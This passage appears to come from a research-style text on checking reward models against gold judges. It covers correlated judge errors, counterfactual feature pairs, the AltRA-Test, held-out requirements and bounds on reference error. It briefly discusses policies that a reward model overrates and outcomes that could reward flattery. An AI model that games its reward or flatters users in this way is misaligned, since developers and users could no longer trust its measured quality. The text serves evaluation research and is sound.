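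*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) illustrates how dependent errors weaken a majority vote. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. If 15 models erred independently and each was right only 70 per cent of the time, their majority would be right about 95 per cent of the time.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it sometimes rejected their correct answers. A weaker judge can therefore score a strong policy too low, even if the two share many errors.

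### More evidence for the judge

Judges from a different pool may still make the same mistakes if they see the same limited evidence. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth, describes this problem. Dentists who label the X-ray that the software analyses can't see anything the X-ray doesn't show. A three-dimensional scan provides an independent reference, but it is still imperfect, detecting only 89 to 91 per cent of the cases that tissue samples confirm.

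A gold judge who reads only a chatbot's answer can miss the same errors as the original raters, because they all see the same evidence. One alternative is to use experts who have enough time to open the cited sources, run the code and read the full log. This method assumes that the extra evidence brings verdicts closer to true human values, U. If experts can examine only a few hundred responses, prediction-powered inference can combine their verdicts with cheaper ones.

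Later outcomes can replace opinions altogether. Whether a repaired program still works after a month doesn't depend on how convincing the explanation sounded. But the outcome has to result from the response, and researchers have to observe it for a representative set of users. Suppose 100 people follow an assistant's advice and 40 report back, 36 of them reporting success. The success rate is 90 per cent among those 40, but it could be anything from 36 to 96 per cent among all 100. Researchers also have to choose the outcome carefully, because return visits, for instance, might reward flattery as much as good advice.

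### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues used pairs of responses that differ in only one feature to find errors in reward models. Such pairs can also test gold judges for a suspected bias.

Rewriting a response to change one feature tends to change other things too. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite each response twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other so that side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

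If pairs of responses differ only in a feature that doesn't affect true quality, the gold judges' average preference for that feature is their bias. In the worked example of raters who overvalue confidence, such pairs would have revealed the bias of 0.2. Someone still has to decide whether confidence deserves any extra credit, and the pairs can't expose bias about features that nobody thought to vary.

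The same pairs can help correct a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the version with the unwanted feature was marked as worse. Average disagreement with the human majority then fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. Because disagreement was still measured against human choices, the improvement may not extend to biases that people share.

Most tests of this kind check that a judge ignores irrelevant changes, so a judge that gave every response the same score would pass them all. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tests whether verdicts change when they should. The researchers made small edits to scientific claims, for example changing "may improve performance in this basin" to a claim about all basins. Human annotators decided which edits made a claim overreach its evidence. The researchers used models from three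 separate families to generate, verify and judge the edits.

Seven language-model judges kept their verdicts after 94.5 per cent of the irrelevant edits but changed them after only 31.9 per cent of the relevant ones. The second figure depends partly on the design, because the researchers asked for graded scores and chose a cut-off that kept verdicts stable on at least 90 per cent of irrelevant edits. With a less strict cut-off, more of the relevant edits would have changed the verdicts. Even so, a judge can be consistent and still miss most of the changes it should detect.

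Chen and colleagues also predicted the labels in five public datasets from surface features alone, and were right on 55 to 67 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. In MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, they predicted 67.4 per cent of the human votes. A reward model could therefore score well above chance on such a set without assessing the content. This doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, since good answers may really look different from bad ones.

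### Checking a model against human judges

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces the AltRA-Test, which developers can use when they want to replace some human gold judges with a language model. The test requires at least three human labels and one model label for each item. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one of them with the model's. It then compares agreement within the all-human panels to agreement within the mixed panels, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

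The model passes if the mixed panels agree almost as much as the human ones. By default, disagreement may rise by 10 per cent, so if human agreement is 0.60, the mixed panels must reach at least 0.56 after allowing for sampling error. About 100 items are often enough. The researchers recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below 0.1 even a model that answers at random sometimes passes.

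They also simulated a bias shared by the humans and the model. Each item had one tempting wrong label, which annotators chose in half of their errors. Models noisier than the humans passed in 2 per cent of runs, and less noisy ones passed in every run. When only the humans had the bias, the less noisy models passed in 91 per cent of runs.

These results are less reassuring than they look. In the main simulation, annotators gave the correct label at least half the time on every item. If the same noise levels applied here, the tempting label was never more common than the correct one, so agreeing with the annotators still meant being mostly right.

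The test can give the wrong result when most people are wrong about the same items. Suppose the judges whom persuasive writing misled on a fifth of the responses call half of all responses good. Their agreement is then 0.64, so a model needs about 0.60 to pass. A perfect judge would lower the mixed panels' agreement to 0.53 and fail, while a judge that was wrong about exactly the responses that usually mislead people would raise it to 0.75 and pass. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors the model shares with the humans. The test is therefore a reasonable way to find cheaper labels of the same kind, but using it could increase the dependence between r and G if the humans resemble the training raters.

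### Holding out whole requirements

The usual held-out set contains new examples but applies the same measure of quality as in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose holding out measures as well. In their framework, each proxy is a single requirement with its own loss function, distribution of situations and maximum acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to stop fully at stop signs and another to avoid rare hazards. Developers train on some requirements and test on others drawn independently from the same collection.

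The paper's simplest method needs 3,506 new requirements, more than most developers could write, to estimate the difference in average squared violation between training and new requirements to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence.

A pass-or-fail check is more practical. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and a developer wants evidence that a policy exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on at most 10 per cent of requirements. The formulas give a sample of 60 requirements with 35 examples each, or 2,100 examples in total. If the policy is worse than that, it has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all 60. But a policy that only just meets its requirements will often fail some by chance.

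This approach could reveal faults like those in the rubrics of Mahmoud's medical experiment, where a panel of models missed problems when using the training rubric that the same models objected to without it. How well the approach works depends on the collection of requirements. Sixty near-duplicates test little more than one does, and if the same judges score every requirement, one weakness in those judges can affect all 60 scores. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to build a collection that represents what people intend, and how to avoid blind spots shared by the model that writes the requirements and the model that learns from them.

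### Bounding the remaining error

None of these methods guarantees that the reference error is zero, but a researcher can calculate how large that error would have to be to change a conclusion. If the average reference error on the policy's responses lies between −δ and +δ, then, apart from sampling error, the true gap lies within δ of the measured gap.

In the earlier example with 500 gold labels, the measured gap was 0.19, give or take 0.03. With δ = 0.10, the true gap is between 0.06 and 0.32. The conclusion that the reward model overrates the policy still holds, as it would for any δ below 0.16.

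For the raters who overvalued confident answers, the measured gap after optimisation was 0.06. With δ = 0.10, the true gap could be anything from −0.04 to 0.16, even without sampling error, so a developer could not conclude that it is below 0.10. The true gap in that example was 0.24. It falls outside the range because the raters' average error was 0.18, and the range is reliable only if δ is at least as large as that error.

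Comparing two checkpoints can double the uncertainty. If the reference error at each checkpoint can be up to δ in either direction, the measured change in the gap can be off by up to 2δ, although an error that is the same at both checkpoints cancels out.

An expert audit of the policy's current responses is the best basis for choosing δ. If two pools disagree, δ should be at least half the difference between their averages, because at least one pool must be that far from the truth. An old estimate may no longer apply, because judges' error rates depend on what they are reading. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting a set of possible values whenever the calibration data don't cover the outputs being evaluated.

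### What to report

Readers can judge a proposed δ only if they know how the researchers obtained the gold labels. A report of a measured gap should therefore state:

- who labelled the responses, including the judges' number, expertise and employer, or the exact version of any model;
- what instructions they followed, how much time they had, and which tools and sources they could use;
- whose outputs they labelled, including the checkpoint, the prompts and the method of sampling;
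- what scale the labels use, and how the researchers put r on the same scale;
- what the gold labels shared with training, such as raters, guidelines, rubrics or model families, and whether anyone used gold scores to choose a checkpoint.

The phrase "held-out expert labels" leaves out almost all of this. A better description might read: "Three pharmacists from an agency that supplied no training data checked 500 randomly chosen answers from the final policy against a drug database. They had no time limit and followed the training raters' safety guidelines." A reader can then see that the guidelines are the most obvious remaining source of shared error.
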